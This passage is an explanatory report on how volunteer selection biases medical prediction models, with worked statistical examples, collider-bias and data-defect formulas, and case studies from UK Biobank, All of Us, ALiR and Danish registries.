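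Delord's clinical example is blood lactate, a strong marker of the risk of dying in intensive care. Doctors measure it when they suspect sepsis or circulatory failure, so patients with a lactate result differ from other patients in ways the rest of the record may not show. Analysts who keep only records with no missing values can therefore introduce further selection after the volunteers have joined. Delord's earlier paper, *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (2026), describes the same problem with a widely used equation for the risk of kidney failure, one version of which needs a urine albumin test. It cites a review of 59 studies in which 81.3% of patients with chronic kidney disease had their kidney function monitored but only 47.4% had the albumin test.

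Severity is often missing too, even when the diagnosis is in the record. Members of UK Biobank who have schizophrenia tend to have milder symptoms and better outcomes, according to research that Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues (2026) cite in *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*. A model that uses the diagnosis without its severity would learn the outcomes of these milder cases and predict them for everyone with schizophrenia.

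### Two causes of joining

Selection can also create a link between two characteristics that are unrelated in the population. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The tosses are independent, but someone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads. Epidemiologists call the bell a collider, because two causes meet in it. Collider bias is the distortion that arises when researchers look only at cases with one value of the collider. In a volunteer cohort the collider is participation, and the data include only people who took part.

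Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, work out the size of the distortion. For two yes-or-no characteristics, their result amounts to this:

odds ratio among volunteers = true odds ratio × (P₁₁ × P₀₀) / (P₁₀ × P₀₁)

P₁₁ is the joining rate of people with both characteristics, P₀₀ is the rate of people with neither, and the other two are the rates of people with only one. The fraction equals 1 when the two characteristics' effects on joining multiply. For example, if each characteristic alone halves the chance of joining, the fraction equals 1 only if people with both join at a quarter of the rate of people with neither. Any other rate creates or changes an association between the characteristics among volunteers.

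The formula also applies to the earlier example, with group and illness as the two characteristics. People in A join at 10% whether or not they fall ill, and the rates in B are 3% and 1.5%. The fraction is (1.5 × 10) / (3 × 10) = 0.5, so the odds ratio between the groups falls from 2.25 to 1.125.

Munafò and colleagues found an apparent case of selection bias in a British birth cohort, the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children. A sub-study of 1,018 mothers and their children included only pairs who had given DNA samples at several points over many years. Smokers were less likely to be included, and mothers with degrees were more likely to be. In the full cohort, a genetic score for smoking had no link with having a degree (odds ratio 1.01). In the sub-study, mothers with higher scores were more likely to have a degree (odds ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.41). The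 interval only just excludes 1, so chance could still be part of the explanation.

The false associations created by selective participation are often weak. When Munafò and colleagues simulated a cohort like UK Biobank, even their strongest selection effects produced a false association of less than 0.01 standard deviations. A bias of that size matters in genetics, where researchers look for effects about as small, but it would hardly change one patient's predicted risk.

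Selective participation can weaken the correlations between ordinary characteristics. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, compared correlations in UK Biobank with those in the Health Survey for England. The correlation between age and overall health was −0.13 in the survey and −0.01 in UK Biobank. For employment status and health, the figures were −0.25 and −0.06. A model trained on the volunteers would learn that health barely declines with age between 40 and 69, probably because older people in poor health tended not to join.

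Collider bias does less harm to a prediction model than to a study of causes, if doctors use the model on people selected in the same way. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical country early in the pandemic that tests only front-line health workers and people sick enough for hospital. Among those tested, health workers have milder illness on average, because nobody else with mild illness gets a test. A model trained on these data would predict milder disease for health workers. It could still predict well for people tested under the same rules in another city, but it would be wrong for the general public.

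Selective participation matters when clinicians use a model's predictions to give advice. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) discusses a cancer risk model built from UK Biobank data. The model's developers suggested that dentists could use its estimates to talk to patients about smoking and drinking. The model predicts lower risk for people with healthy habits, but part of that difference could be due to who volunteered. If so, a patient who quit smoking might benefit less than the model implies.

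### People with no chance of appearing

The condition for harmless selection also requires common support, which means that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of appearing in the data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) formally assumes common support in its method for estimating how much worse a model could perform outside its training data. All of Us violates this assumption because it excludes some groups of people, including many with advanced dementia.

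If nobody from B joins, a developer has no data on the risk in B, and the model will probably give B the same 10% as A. With a numerical input such as age, the model extends the pattern it learned from the volunteers. If they were aged 40 to 69, this may work well for someone who is 39, since the risk at that age is unlikely to differ much from the risk at 40. It is much less safe for someone who is 85. In all these cases, the developer has no data to check the result against. Weighting can correct some kinds of selection by making under-represented people count for more, but only if the data include at least one such person.

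### What a random test set can and cannot detect

Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they set aside before training. This is a good way to detect overfitting, in which a model has in effect memorised its training cases. But everyone in the test set is also a volunteer, so the test compares the model's predictions with P(Y | X, S = 1), the same quantity the model learned.

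The table gives the results for the two-group example, assuming a cohort large enough that chance plays no part. The true risks are 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

| Who joins | Predicted risk, A | Predicted risk, B | AUC in test set | AUC in target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fewer from B, group is an input | 10% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Fewer from B, group is not an input | 12% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
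| People who fall ill half as likely to join, both groups | 5.3% | 11.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| People who fall ill half as likely to join, B only | 10% | 11.1% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| People who fall ill 40% as likely to join, B only | 10% | 9.1% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Nobody from B | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every row, the predicted risks are perfectly calibrated in the test set because they equal the rates among volunteers. They are calibrated in the target population only in the top two rows.

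Ranking is less affected, but it gets worse when selection changes different people's risks by different amounts. If the participation rate for people in B who fall ill is 1.2% instead of 1.5%, the model ranks B below A. Its AUC is then 0.40 in the population, which is worse than chance, but 0.51 in the test set. A real model has many inputs, so its ranking can get worse well before it reverses completely. For instance, if the model gives too little weight to group, it may rank a slightly older person from A above someone from B whose true risk is higher.

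The test set can also make a correct model look wrong. If only B's joining rates depend on illness, a model that gave B its true risk of 20% would appear to overestimate, since only 11.1% of B's volunteers fell ill. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) reports simulations in which a perfectly calibrated model seemed to predict too much risk when people without the outcome were more likely to be in the data. A developer who chose between models by such test results would reject the correct model in favor of one that underestimates risk.

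A model's AUC can differ between two sets of people even when its predicted risks are correct in both. When fewer people from group B join but group is an input, the risks are all correct, yet the AUC is 0.58 among volunteers and 0.60 in the population. The AUC is higher in the population because the two groups are more evenly mixed there, so the model can tell more pairs of people apart. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, expects this pattern for models that predict future illness from its causes, where a change in the mix of patients alters AUC but not calibration. For models that diagnose a disease from its effects, a change in how common the disease is alters calibration but not AUC.

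To test the idea, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. External validation means testing a finished model on people from a different dataset. The variance of the change in AUC was about eight times as large for models of future illness as for diagnostic models. The evidence is thin, since only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models and the data included no measure of calibration. Van Amsterdam also warns that many real models mix causes and effects.

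Few researchers seem to be working on the problem in medicine. Chauhan and colleagues searched PubMed for articles on risk prediction with machine learning and found 14,023. Only 138 also matched a search for selection bias or participant bias, and only three of those proposed solutions, each specific to its setting. The search would have missed papers that use other terms for the problem.

### Too few people and the wrong people

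A model can also be wrong about a group because the data contain too few of its members. This sampling error, unlike bias, shrinks as more people join. Suppose the joining rates in group B stay at 3% and 1.5%, and three studies recruit 27, 270 and 2,700 of its members. In each study, one volunteer in nine falls ill.

| Volunteers from B | Cases | Estimated risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
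| 27 | 3 | 11.1% | 4% to 28% |
| 270 | 30 | 11.1% | 8% to 15% |
| 2,700 | 300 | 11.1% | 10% to 12% |

The true risk is 20%. The smallest study's interval includes this value but is too wide to be much use, while the larger studies have narrower intervals around the wrong value. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind reduces the sampling error but not the bias of 8.9 points. The number of cases matters more here than the total number of participants, because a study with thousands of members from a group may still include only a handful who fell ill.

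Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng derives an exact expression for the error of an average taken from any sample, random or not:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- ρ is the data defect correlation, the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and having the outcome. It is negative if people with the outcome are less likely to join.
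- f is the share of the population in the data. The middle term is zero if everyone is included and grows as the share falls.
- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. It measures how much people differ, and if they were all the same, a single person would be enough. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average of p, it equals √(p(1 − p)).

The identity follows from algebra and assumes only that the recorded values are correct. In the covariate shift example, 12,500 of 200,000 people join, so f is 0.0625 and the middle term is 3.87. With an average risk of 15%, σ is 0.357. The correlation between joining and falling ill is −0.0217, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible. Multiplying the three terms gives −0.03, which is the 3-point gap between 12% and 15%.

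This small correlation causes a large error because it is still far larger than random sampling would typically produce. In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1 / √(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. For 200,000 people this is 0.0022, roughly a tenth of the volunteers' figure. Meng also calculates that a random sample of approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) people would have the same typical error as the volunteer sample. Here, 12,500 volunteers estimate the average risk about as accurately as a random sample of 142 people.

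In UK Biobank, 4.4% of members were in poor health, compared with 9.3% of people in the census. By the same calculation, a random sample of about 35 people would typically come as close to the census figure as UK Biobank did with half a million. This applies only to the raw percentage in poor health, and the cohort is far more useful for many other purposes.

Meng's paper deals with averages and leaves predictions for individuals to a sequel, but the identity also holds within any set of people who share the same inputs. The sample average within such a set is the risk that the model learns. In the covariate shift example, ρ is −0.0217 in the whole population but zero within A and within B, so a model with group as an input learns the correct risks. If people in B who fall ill join at half the rate of the others, ρ within B is −0.037, and the 2,700 volunteers from B estimate its risk only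 about as accurately as 20 people chosen at random from B would.

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the volunteers alone, because all of them have S = 1 and the correlation also depends on people with S = 0. Meng could estimate it for a survey of American voters because the 2016 election later showed how the electorate had voted. The correlation between taking part in the survey and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Medicine has no equivalent of an election result, so researchers have to get information about people who did not volunteer from a census, a disease registry or a probability sample, which is a random sample from a list of the population with known chances of invitation.

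## Measured performance gaps in models trained on volunteers

Researchers would ideally measure how much selection harms a model by training it on volunteers and testing it on people who had not volunteered, using the same measurements for both groups. They can rarely do this because people who stay out of a study do not supply the watch readings, scans or blood samples that the model needs as inputs. Most of the direct evidence comes from external validations, which test the model on a second dataset that usually differs from the first in other ways besides who is included.

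### One Covid-19 model, two sets of Fitbit wearers

American Life in Realtime (ALiR) comes closer to the ideal than most studies. Researchers at the University of Southern California recruited its members from the Understanding America Study, an internet panel of about 9,500 adults. According to *Behind closed doors*, the panel's staff draw ZIP codes at random and then addresses within them, so every household in the sample has a known chance of selection. They contact households by post, telephone and internet, give offline households a tablet and a connection, and pay $20 per half-hour of survey time.

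*American Life in Realtime* (2023), the team's account of the design, reports that 1,038 people enrolled and all received a Fitbit. According to the UAS panel's consent form, staff would post the device once people had agreed to take part. Participants then had a week to install two apps, and the study lasted a year. Nobody had to own a watch or pay for home internet to join.

People invited at random could still refuse. The panel's response rates can overstate participation because they count only people who have already joined. When the panel invited 10,279 members to a Covid-19 survey in 2020 and 2021, 88% of active members agreed, but that figure excludes households that had declined to join. The panel also leaves out people living in institutions and those who speak neither English nor Spanish.

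In a study published in PNAS Nexus in October 2025, Chaturvedi and colleagues trained a model on ALiR data to detect Covid-19. They trained a second model of the same design on data from 14,133 All of Us participants who had linked their own Fitbits, then tested each model on its own dataset and on outside data.

| Training data | People | AUC in its own data | AUC outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiR | 1,038 enrolled | 0.84 | 0.84 |
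| All of Us device owners | 14,133 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The All of Us model's AUC fell from 0.93 on All of Us data to 0.68 on outside data, a 27% drop that removed 58% of its advantage over chance. Given one infected and one uninfected person, it ranked them in the wrong order 7% of the time on All of Us data and 32% of the time on outside data. The losses were largest among older women and non-White participants.

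A shortage of training data cannot explain the overall fall, because the All of Us model was trained on nearly 14 times as many people. The ALiR result also shows that a model of this design can reach 0.84 with Fitbit data from a cross-section of adults.

Scarce data is a plausible reason for the losses among non-White participants. In the All of Us data that Yadav and colleagues analysed, 5.0% of the people who linked their own Fitbit were Black. At that rate, the model would have had data from about 700 Black participants, and it could learn what infection looks like in that group only from those with a recorded infection.

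The losses among older women are harder to explain this way. Most people in the own-device group were women, and Carrier and Navalta found that All of Us participants with Fitbit records were slightly older on average than those without (57.1 against 56.5 years). A model trained on data from many older women can still perform poorly for older women in general if those who buy fitness trackers are unusually active or healthy. That would fit the pattern, but no published breakdown of the All of Us device owners confirms it or rules it out.

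### Labels, timing and the number of cases

The AUC of 0.93 needs explaining as much as the 0.68. A model's AUC can be too high in its own data if the cases there are easy to pick out for reasons unrelated to infection. Suppose most of the recorded infections fell in winter, while the readings from uninfected people came from the whole year. People walk less in winter, so a model could get a good AUC partly by detecting the season. It would lose that advantage in a dataset where infections were spread more evenly across the year.

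Differences in labelling could have a similar effect. *Long COVID risk by pre-infection symptoms and functional status* identified infections in All of Us in three ways: a positive laboratory test, the participant's own report in a survey, or a diagnosis code in the medical record. Each method finds different people. Someone with a diagnosis code has usually seen a doctor, so they were probably sicker than average and their heart rate probably changed more. Someone who tested positive at home and told no one counts as uninfected. A model trained mostly on the sicker group would appear accurate on similar cases but miss many mild ones. If infections were identified differently in the two datasets, some of the fall in AUC is due to labelling.

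The date of data collection matters because Covid-19 changed over time. The All of Us survey on Covid-19 ran in six rounds from May 2020 to February 2021, according to *A national examination of discrimination, resilience, and depressive symptoms*. By then, few Americans had been vaccinated, and the milder Omicron variant had not appeared. A model trained on infections from that period would probably perform worse on infections from 2022, even in the same people.

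The watches may differ too. *A method for intelligent allocation of diagnostic testing*, which also studied Covid-19, identifies the variety of devices in bring-your-own-device studies as a source of noise. To address this, it divided the data into sets with the same device type or sampling frequency. The wearable data in All of Us comes only from Fitbits, but the devices may be of any model and age.

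Chance is a weaker explanation, at least for the overall result. If the outside test had 100 infected people and 900 uninfected ones, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.68 would, by a standard approximation, run from 0.62 to 0.74, well below 0.93. For a subgroup with the same AUC but only 10 infected and 90 uninfected people, it would run from 0.49 to 0.87. So the model almost certainly performed worse on the outside test, but the ranking of groups by how much performance fell is much less certain unless each group had a good number of cases.

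The comparison is still the best direct evidence that how researchers recruit people affects how well a wearable model works for others. But it measures the whole difference between two datasets, and selection may account for all of the 0.25 difference or only half.

### Delphi-2M in Britain and Denmark

A much larger test found almost no loss of performance. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M on the medical histories of 402,799 UK Biobank members. It works much like the language models behind chatbots, but it processes sequences of diagnoses instead of words. The model receives each person's diagnosis codes and their age at each diagnosis, along with their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It then estimates the rates of 1,256 possible next diagnoses and of death. Researchers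 can simulate the rest of a person's life by drawing an event from those rates, adding it to the history and repeating the process.

Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model, without changing its parameters, to 1.93 million people in Danish disease registries. The registries cover the population without asking anyone to volunteer, so this tested the model outside a volunteer sample. The average AUC was 0.69 in UK Biobank and 0.67 in Denmark.

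The AUC difference of 0.02 between UK Biobank and a population of non-volunteers in another country is small. Within UK Biobank, the average AUC fell from 0.76 for the next diagnosis to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead, a difference three times as large. However, the average covers many hundreds of diseases, so predictions for a few could have become much worse without noticeably changing it.

Delphi-2M's AUC of 0.97 for death measures only how well the model ranks people by risk, not whether its predicted rates are accurate. In UK Biobank, those rates closely matched the observed ones in each five-year age bracket, but Fry and colleagues found that participants aged 70 to 74 died at about half the national rate. A model that reproduces that rate will predict about 54 deaths among men of that age for every 100 that occur nationally, and about 45 among women.

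Shmatko and colleagues report that the model learned biases from its training data. One arises because members' histories go back to childhood, but only people who survived until recruitment could join. If 100 people develop a serious illness at 30 and 20 of them die before they are 40, the cohort can recruit only from the 80 survivors. The training data then show a zero risk of death over those ten years, when the true risk is 20%. The bias is smaller at older ages but still present, since a man who joined at 65 could not have died at 55.

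Models also learn patterns in how doctors record diagnoses. Shmatko and colleagues note that the next diagnosis often follows from an acute illness or from doctors refining an earlier diagnosis over a few weeks or months. A model that predicts the refined diagnosis has learned about British doctors' record-keeping as well as about disease, and the record-keeping patterns may not hold elsewhere.

These biases can also spread to other models. Delphi-2M can generate complete artificial health histories from birth, and Shmatko and colleagues suggest that developers could protect privacy by training models on these instead of real patients' data. The artificial histories reproduce UK Biobank's disease rates by age and sex. A developer who used them would therefore get a healthy cohort's disease rates, and the dataset would contain no volunteers' records to show where those rates came from.

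### A cancer model that ranked people better elsewhere

In one recent case, the AUC went up. *Machine learning for population-level risk prediction of future cholangiocarcinoma* (van Haag, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for finding people at risk of bile duct cancer, which is rare and usually discovered too late for surgery. The researchers reduced more than 150 UK Biobank inputs to a handful that any clinic would have, chiefly earlier bile duct disease and a liver enzyme called GGT. They trained the model on members from centres in England and held back those from Scotland, Wales and Newcastle for testing, then tested it on three other datasets.

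| Dataset | How people got into it | People | Cancers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Volunteered by invitation | 487,495 | 649 | 0.71 |
| Penn Medicine Biobank | Joined as patients | 2,638 | 28 | 0.77 |
| All of Us | Volunteered, with a more diverse membership | 330,433 | 362 | 0.80 |
| Japanese claims database | Had health insurance | 8,425,522 | 723 | 0.80 |

The UK Biobank counts cover the whole cohort, but the AUC is for the 91,138 people held out. The Japanese result is the most relevant because people enter a claims database by having and using insurance, whether or not they are interested in research.

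van Haag and colleagues give very narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.764 to 0.778 for the Penn biobank. With only 28 cancers, the approximation used above for Covid-19 gives something more like 0.67 to 0.87, so the published interval probably reflects some other kind of variation, such as differences between repeated runs. The UK Biobank test set would have had about 120 cancers if they were evenly spread, which gives an interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.76. The improvement at Penn could easily be chance. The improvements in All of Us and Japan probably are not.

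The model may have ranked Japanese patients better than British ones because of differences in follow-up and in the people without cancer. Its performance declined as the time between assessment and diagnosis grew, and UK Biobank has followed its members for well over a decade. A dataset with shorter follow-up would contain mostly cancers that appeared soon after the assessment, which are easier to predict in any country because the liver enzyme may already have been rising when it was measured. The mix of people without cancer also affects performance, since future cancer patients are easier to distinguish from healthy people than from other patients at a liver clinic.

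Van Haag and colleagues calibrated the model on UK Biobank and applied it elsewhere without refitting it, so its predicted risks may not hold in other populations. Bile duct cancer appeared in 0.13% of UK Biobank members but in only 0.009% of people in the Japanese database, where it was about a fifteenth as common. Different lengths of follow-up must explain part of the difference. Even so, a risk that is right for a 60-year-old in Leeds would probably be much too high for someone in Osaka with the same five results, unless those results capture the reasons for the rest.

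Van Haag and colleagues want to use the model to choose whom to send for a scan, and for that purpose ranking people by risk matters most. At one cut-off in All of Us, doctors would have to screen 79 people for each cancer found. The model relies on signs closely connected with the disease, and an inflamed bile duct seems to raise the risk whether or not the person volunteers for research.

### Different people or different measurements

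*Deep learning to predict left ventricular hypertrophy from the electrocardiogram* (Naderi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting thickened heart muscle, trained on heart tracings and clinical data from 48,835 UK Biobank members who had also had a heart scan. Its AUC was 0.97 in UK Biobank but 0.78 in 1,423 people from a study that randomly sampled the local population in north-eastern Germany. The fall is difficult to interpret, but sampling error alone does not explain it, because the confidence interval for the German result, based on 83 cases, is about 0.72 to 0.84.

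At first glance, the fall in performance looks like a result of selection bias. The scanned participants had volunteered twice, once for UK Biobank and again for the scan, and Lyall and colleagues had shown that they were healthier than the rest of UK Biobank. Compared with the German participants, they were older (65 against 52 on average), and far fewer of them smoked (5.5% against 21.4%) or had the condition (1.5% against 5.8%).

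But by van Amsterdam's rule for diagnostic models, the difference in the condition's prevalence should not by itself have reduced the AUC much. The rule applies only roughly here, because the model combined the heart tracing, which is largely an effect of the thickened muscle, with blood pressure, which is a cause of it.

Naderi and colleagues name three likely reasons for the fall: the participants' clinical profile, how each study recorded the tracings, and how each labelled the scans. Their figures show why these are hard to separate. Among people with thickened muscle, the average heart mass for body size was nearly the same in the two studies (70.4 g/m² in Britain and 71.7 in Germany). Among people without it, the German average was higher (48.3 against 43.8), so people with and without thickened muscle were harder to tell apart in Germany. Healthy Germans in the sample may really have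 had heavier hearts than healthy British volunteers, or the two studies may have traced the edge of the muscle differently on the scans.

A simple example shows that quite different problems can produce almost the same AUC. Suppose a model detects infection from resting heart rate alone. Infection raises the rate by 6 beats a minute on average, and within both the infected and the uninfected group the rate varies with a standard deviation of 4. If the readings follow a bell curve, then

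AUC = Φ(difference in averages / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Here the AUC is Φ(1.06), or 0.86. The table shows what happens to it when the model moves to a new dataset in which one thing has changed.

| What is different in the new dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 |
| The watch adds random error with a standard deviation of 4 beats | 0.77 |
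| Infections are milder and raise the rate by 4 beats | 0.76 |
| One in five people labelled infected was not | 0.78 |

Of the three possible causes, only the milder infections involve a difference between the people in the two datasets. A researcher who saw only that the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 could not tell which cause was responsible, and in practice all three may occur together.

Models trained on patients can also perform poorly on volunteers. Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning identifies proteomic risk factors across 23 diseases*, trained a model to distinguish 23 diseases using 1,462 blood proteins (this Meng is not the statistician who wrote about big data). The data covered 3,879 people from one Swedish and one Turkish biobank. The model identified some blood cancers perfectly in held-out samples from those biobanks, but it failed on the volunteers in UK Biobank.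 Meng and colleagues attributed this partly to a different measuring platform.

That explanation is plausible because the technique reports relative amounts of each protein. A reading of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other readings made the same way. If a model has learned to associate readings above 3 with a certain cancer, and another laboratory's process makes every reading one unit higher, the model will wrongly predict that cancer in many healthy people.

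The timing of the blood samples changed along with the platform. The patients gave blood at diagnosis, before any treatment, whereas UK Biobank members gave it when they joined the study, which for many was years before or after a diagnosis. A protein that rises when a tumour is large may be normal five years earlier. The failure followed a change of instrument, a change in the stage of disease and a change from patients to volunteers, so it is weak evidence of healthy volunteer bias.

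Across these studies, models that used recorded diagnoses and ordinary blood tests kept their ranking ability, while the large losses occurred in models that used a detailed signal from a watch, a heart tracing or a protein panel. This pattern would be expected if measurement explains a good part of the losses. The ALiR model is an exception, because it used Fitbit readings and lost no ranking ability. The studies cover only a handful of models, none chosen at random, so they cannot establish whether measurement is the explanation.

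### Telling the two apart

Researchers can test for measurement differences by measuring the same people both ways. A laboratory can run a few hundred stored blood samples on both protein platforms, and a wearable study can ask some owners of old watches to wear a new one on the other wrist. If the model's predictions for the same person on the same day differ between the two measurements, selection cannot explain the difference.

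Researchers can also train a new model on the second dataset. If a model trained and tested on Germans also got an AUC of about 0.78, the German tracings would be harder to read. If it got 0.95, the British model must have learned something that did not carry over, though that could be a quirk of British machines. With 83 cases, the new model might also do badly just from lack of data.

All of Us already has the data for a cleaner comparison than most. A developer could train a model on the participants who linked their own Fitbits and test it on those who received one free. Both groups would wear the same brand of watch, and the developer could label infections in both from the same surveys and health records. Fulda and colleagues showed that the people in the two groups differ a good deal.

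This test would still leave some differences between the groups. According to *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset*, the people with free watches joined that part of the study between February 2021 and September 2023 and chose between two lines of Fitbit that went through several versions in that time. A developer would have to compare infections from the same months and, ideally, the same watch models. Everyone in both groups also volunteered for All of Us, so the test could show the effect of owning a watch but not of joining the programme.

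Selection and measurement sometimes cannot be separated, because a person's health affects how well the device measures them. In *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026) studied Fitbit data from 11,901 people and examined a common rule that discards any day with less than ten hours of wear. The rule removed 74.4% of the days recorded by people with major depression, compared with 20.9% in the comparison group. The remaining days presumably come from the people whose depression disrupts their routine least, or from their better weeks. A model trained on those days would include people with depression but probably underrepresent the periods when their illness is most disruptive.

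### How much is known about particular groups

Overall results can hide large differences between groups, and developers often have too little data to check for them. The heart model is an extreme case because its British training group was 96.7% White European and its German test group was 100%. Neither the 0.97 nor the 0.78 is useful for judging how well it would work for a Black or South Asian patient.

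van Haag and colleagues describe their cancer model as working across ethnicities, and its results in Japan and in the more diverse All of Us cohort support that in a broad sense. But comparing one country's dataset with another's is different from comparing groups within one dataset. For a model with an AUC near 0.80, each of two groups needs about 220 cases before the 95% interval for the difference between their AUCs narrows to plus or minus 0.05. All of Us had 362 bile duct cancers altogether.

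Small test sets can also make a model look fairer than it is. Meng and colleagues compared their protein model's performance in men and women, in people above and below 60, and in heavier and lighter people, and found no significant differences. They held back 30% of the samples for testing, which for schizophrenia means about 30 patients, or 15 of each sex if evenly divided. A test that small would detect only the largest gaps. The checks also used samples from the same two biobanks as the training data, so they did not reveal that the model would fail in UK Biobank.

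The datasets behind the newest wearable models are large enough for much better checks of performance across groups. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) describes an Apple model that uses records from a study of more than 278,000 people, with up to five years of data each. Its researchers believe this is the largest and most diverse wearable dataset anyone has used, but say it does not fully represent the United States. Participants must be adults living in the country who agree to take part through Apple's research app, and the readings come from an Apple Watch and an iPhone. With that many participants, Apple can measure how well its model performs for older Black women who own an Apple Watch, but to include those who don't, it would have to send them a device, as ALiR did.

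## Comparing a volunteer dataset with its target population

Before training a model on a volunteer dataset, developers can find many of its gaps by comparing the volunteers with a benchmark, a second dataset that describes the target population more accurately.

Developers should first write down who the model is for. If the developers of the diabetes model in the earlier example compared All of Us with all American adults, the benchmark would include millions of people who already have diabetes, whom the model will never assess.

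Each common benchmark covers only part of what developers need. A census counts nearly everyone but collects little health information. A health survey collects data on smoking and may include blood pressure measurements, but it reaches only a few thousand people, and some of those invited refuse to take part. A disease registry records almost every diagnosed case in a region but nothing about people without the disease. Developers will often want the census for age and neighbourhood, the survey for smoking and weight, and the registry for outcomes.

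Developers must then make the two datasets comparable by restricting both to the same ages, places and years, applying any weights supplied with the survey, and recoding the answers into shared categories. Suppose 12% of a population smokes daily and another 3% smokes occasionally. If the cohort's questionnaire covers only daily smoking and the survey covers any smoking, 12% of a perfectly representative cohort would count as smokers, compared with 15% in the survey, and the cohort would wrongly appear to have too few smokers.

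### One characteristic at a time

Significance tests are of little use for this comparison, because in a cohort of half a million people even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Analysts often use the standardised difference instead, which does not grow with the size of the dataset. It is a close relative of the Cohen's d in the imaging comparison:

standardised difference = (cohort average − benchmark average) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

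Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two datasets. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the averages are the two proportions, and s² is p(1 − p). Many analysts treat anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible, though this is only a convention. The percentages that Fry and colleagues published for men aged 45 to 54 give these results:

| Characteristic | UK Biobank | General population | Standardised difference |
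|---|---|---|---|
| Obese | 25.6% | 31.5% | −0.13 |
| Smokes now | 15% | 22% | −0.18 |
| Reports diabetes | 4.5% | 8.1% | −0.15 |

Diabetes and obesity have about the same standardised difference, although diabetes is nearly half as common in the cohort as in the population and obesity is only a fifth less common. The measure is even more misleading for rarer conditions. If a disease affects 1% of the population and 0.5% of the volunteers, the standardised difference is −0.06, which most analysts would accept. Developers should also look at the ratio of the two percentages for any condition that the model predicts or depends on.

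### Combinations of characteristics

A cohort can match its benchmark on every characteristic separately and still lack a whole group of people. For example, if half the people in both datasets are women and a fifth are aged 65 or over, the cohort could still include no women aged 65 or over, because all of its older members could be men.

| Per 1,000 people | Target population | Cohort |
|---|---|---|
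| Men under 65 | 400 | 305 |
| Women under 65 | 400 | 495 |
| Men 65 or over | 100 | 195 |
| Women 65 or over | 100 | 5 |
| All women | 500 | 500 |
| Everyone 65 or over | 200 | 200 |

The standardised differences for age group and sex are both zero, yet the cohort has one older woman for every twenty it should have.

Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Five age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and five levels of deprivation make 250 combinations, and a benchmark survey of 5,000 people would average only 20 people in each. Developers can choose in advance the few combinations that matter most for the model's use and check those by hand. To search the rest, they can train a classifier to tell cohort members from benchmark members.

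Researchers combine the two datasets, label each row 1 if it comes from the cohort and 0 if it comes from the benchmark, and train a classifier to predict the label from the characteristics that both datasets contain. They then test it on held-back rows. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the datasets apart, and a higher AUC means that it has detected a difference. When the UCLA biobank researchers compared enrolled patients with other patients, the AUC was 0.85. It fell to 0.69 among patients with a family doctor at UCLA, which showed that much of the difference was related to whether patients had one.

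The classifier has to be able to consider characteristics together. In the table's example, one that adds an effect of age to an effect of sex gets an AUC of 0.50, because neither has any effect by itself. One that can treat older women as a separate group gets 0.62. The developers can then look at the benchmark members whom the classifier rated least likely to belong to the cohort, who would here be the older women. (The same scores can also supply weights for correcting the mismatch.)

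A small group can be missing from the cohort even when the AUC is low. If a group that makes up 1% of the population is absent and everyone else is present in proportion, the best possible AUC is only 0.505. A high AUC can result from differences in how the data were recorded. If nurses weighed the volunteers to the nearest 100 grams and the survey's respondents gave their weight in whole kilograms, a classifier could separate the two groups by the decimals. Even a real difference between the groups may do no harm if the medical model includes the characteristic that differs among its inputs.

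### Outcome rates: cancer in UK Biobank

Comparing outcome rates can reveal differences that no questionnaire recorded. The 2025 *BMC Medicine* study *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* followed 466,163 participants who had no cancer when they joined, for a median of 12 years. It compared their cancer incidence with national rates using the standardised incidence ratio (SIR), which is the number of cases observed divided by the number expected from those rates. A ratio below 1 means fewer cases than expected.

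The researchers calculated the expected number of cancer cases by adding up the national rates for each member's sex and birth year over the ages at which they had followed that person. If the rates add up to R, the person's expected chance of cancer is 1 − e^(−R). For example, a woman whose yearly rates add up to 0.12 contributes 0.113 of an expected case. The total for all members was 52,840 expected cases, while the registries recorded 47,535.

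| Group | Observed cases | Expected cases | SIR |
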